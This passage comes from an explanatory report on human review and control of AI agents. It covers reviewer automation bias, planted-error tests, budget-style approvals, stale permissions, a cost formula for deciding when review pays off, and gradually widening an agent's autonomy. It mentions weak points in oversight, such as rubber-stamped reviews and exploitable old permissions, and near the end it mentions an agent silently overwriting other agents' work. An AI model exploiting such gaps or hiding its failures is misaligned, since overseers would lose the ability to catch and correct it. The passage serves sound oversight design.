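Reviewers also become less careful with practice. Reid and colleagues describe automation bias, in which reviewers trust a system because it is usually right, and decision fatigue, in which repeated requests lead reviewers to approve without thinking. Over time, reviewers may lose the skills they need to judge the work. The study cites research on these effects but gives no figure for how many agent errors reviewers miss.

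IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take. Very few rejections may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but they may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Reid and colleagues suggest a better test, planting known errors among the real requests. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%. If the reviewer also catches six real errors, there were probably about ten, so about four got through. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Reid and colleagues also recommend comparing these results with decisions that reviewers make on past cases when they have plenty of time.

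The Five Eyes agencies suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate importance and adding a person when the stakes are high. Evidence that models share many of their mistakes weakens the case for relying on several agents, and a fixed rule would often be a better second check than another agent.

A more promising reply to the overload is to ask people for fewer and more important decisions. The companies in IMDA's framework do this in several ways:

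- **Approve a budget instead of each payment.** Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses and a ceiling for the total transfer. Every action passes through secure hardware, which blocks anything outside those limits. A wrong payment within the limits could still go through.
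- **Let agents work where mistakes do little harm.** GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, found that constant requests burdened users of its coding agents. It now lets them choose an isolated environment in which agents can run some commands without asking.
- **Let an approval last.** In Tencent's coding tool, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can last for a whole project. The tool asks again if a later command looks suspicious.

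The last method avoids the most interruptions but can bring back stale reads. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can exploit an old permission if the system checks it only at the start. Even a single approval can go out of date. If a manager approves an email at 10:00 and the agent sends it at 11:00, the price it quotes may have changed. Human approval lengthens the gap between reading and acting, so the software should recheck the relevant facts after approval and before acting.

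Reid and colleagues also recommend giving approvers the authority to pause an agent, withdraw its access and reverse actions that aren't yet final. IMDA adds that the system should refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. Such a refusal, like an emergency stop, is safest between steps.

### What strict limits cost

An organisation that followed the Five Eyes advice literally would give up many of the uses that make agents attractive. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage, because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list. The usual solution is to restrict the agent until the list is short enough to assess, but this also rules out the flexible work companies wanted it to do. IMDA likewise considers constant human oversight of every agent impractical at scale.

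The usual answer is to match the controls to the stakes. In simple terms, a review is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss from an error and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of errors and each review costs €1. If an error costs €20 to put right, a review saves an average of €0.12 and isn't worth it. If the error is a contract that would lose the company €50,000, a review saves €300. Making an action reversible lowers *L*, and so lets the company drop reviews without taking much more risk.

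The calculation leaves out losses that fall on outsiders unless the company chooses to count them. For example, the gym customer's lost place on the waiting list would not appear in the accounts of the assistant's user. The calculation also treats errors as separate events. Resetting one password by mistake is harmless, but an agent that resets 5,000 within a minute can lock out an entire company, so even an action that is harmless on its own needs a cap on its total. Reid and colleagues note that many copies of one agent can repeat the same flaw, and they recommend hard limits on how often each agent may act.

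Dayos, the automation company that sorted its IT requests by severity and reversibility, doesn't let its agent carry out the riskiest ones. Replacing the old ticketing system with the agent still cut annual licence costs by $121,000, according to IMDA. IMDA doesn't report how many mistakes the company's audits have found, so the case is better evidence that a company can save money under strict limits than that the limits are strict enough.

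The stricter and the more permissive advice overlap, because the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends widening an agent's freedom gradually. GovTech began by limiting access to its own employees and low-risk systems, with no connections to outside tools, and is now extending access to other agencies. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of assessing an agent somewhat like an apprentice, on a record built up over time. That record is useful only if someone checks for silent failures. Otherwise, an agent that has been overwriting other agents' work for months will appear to qualify for more freedom.
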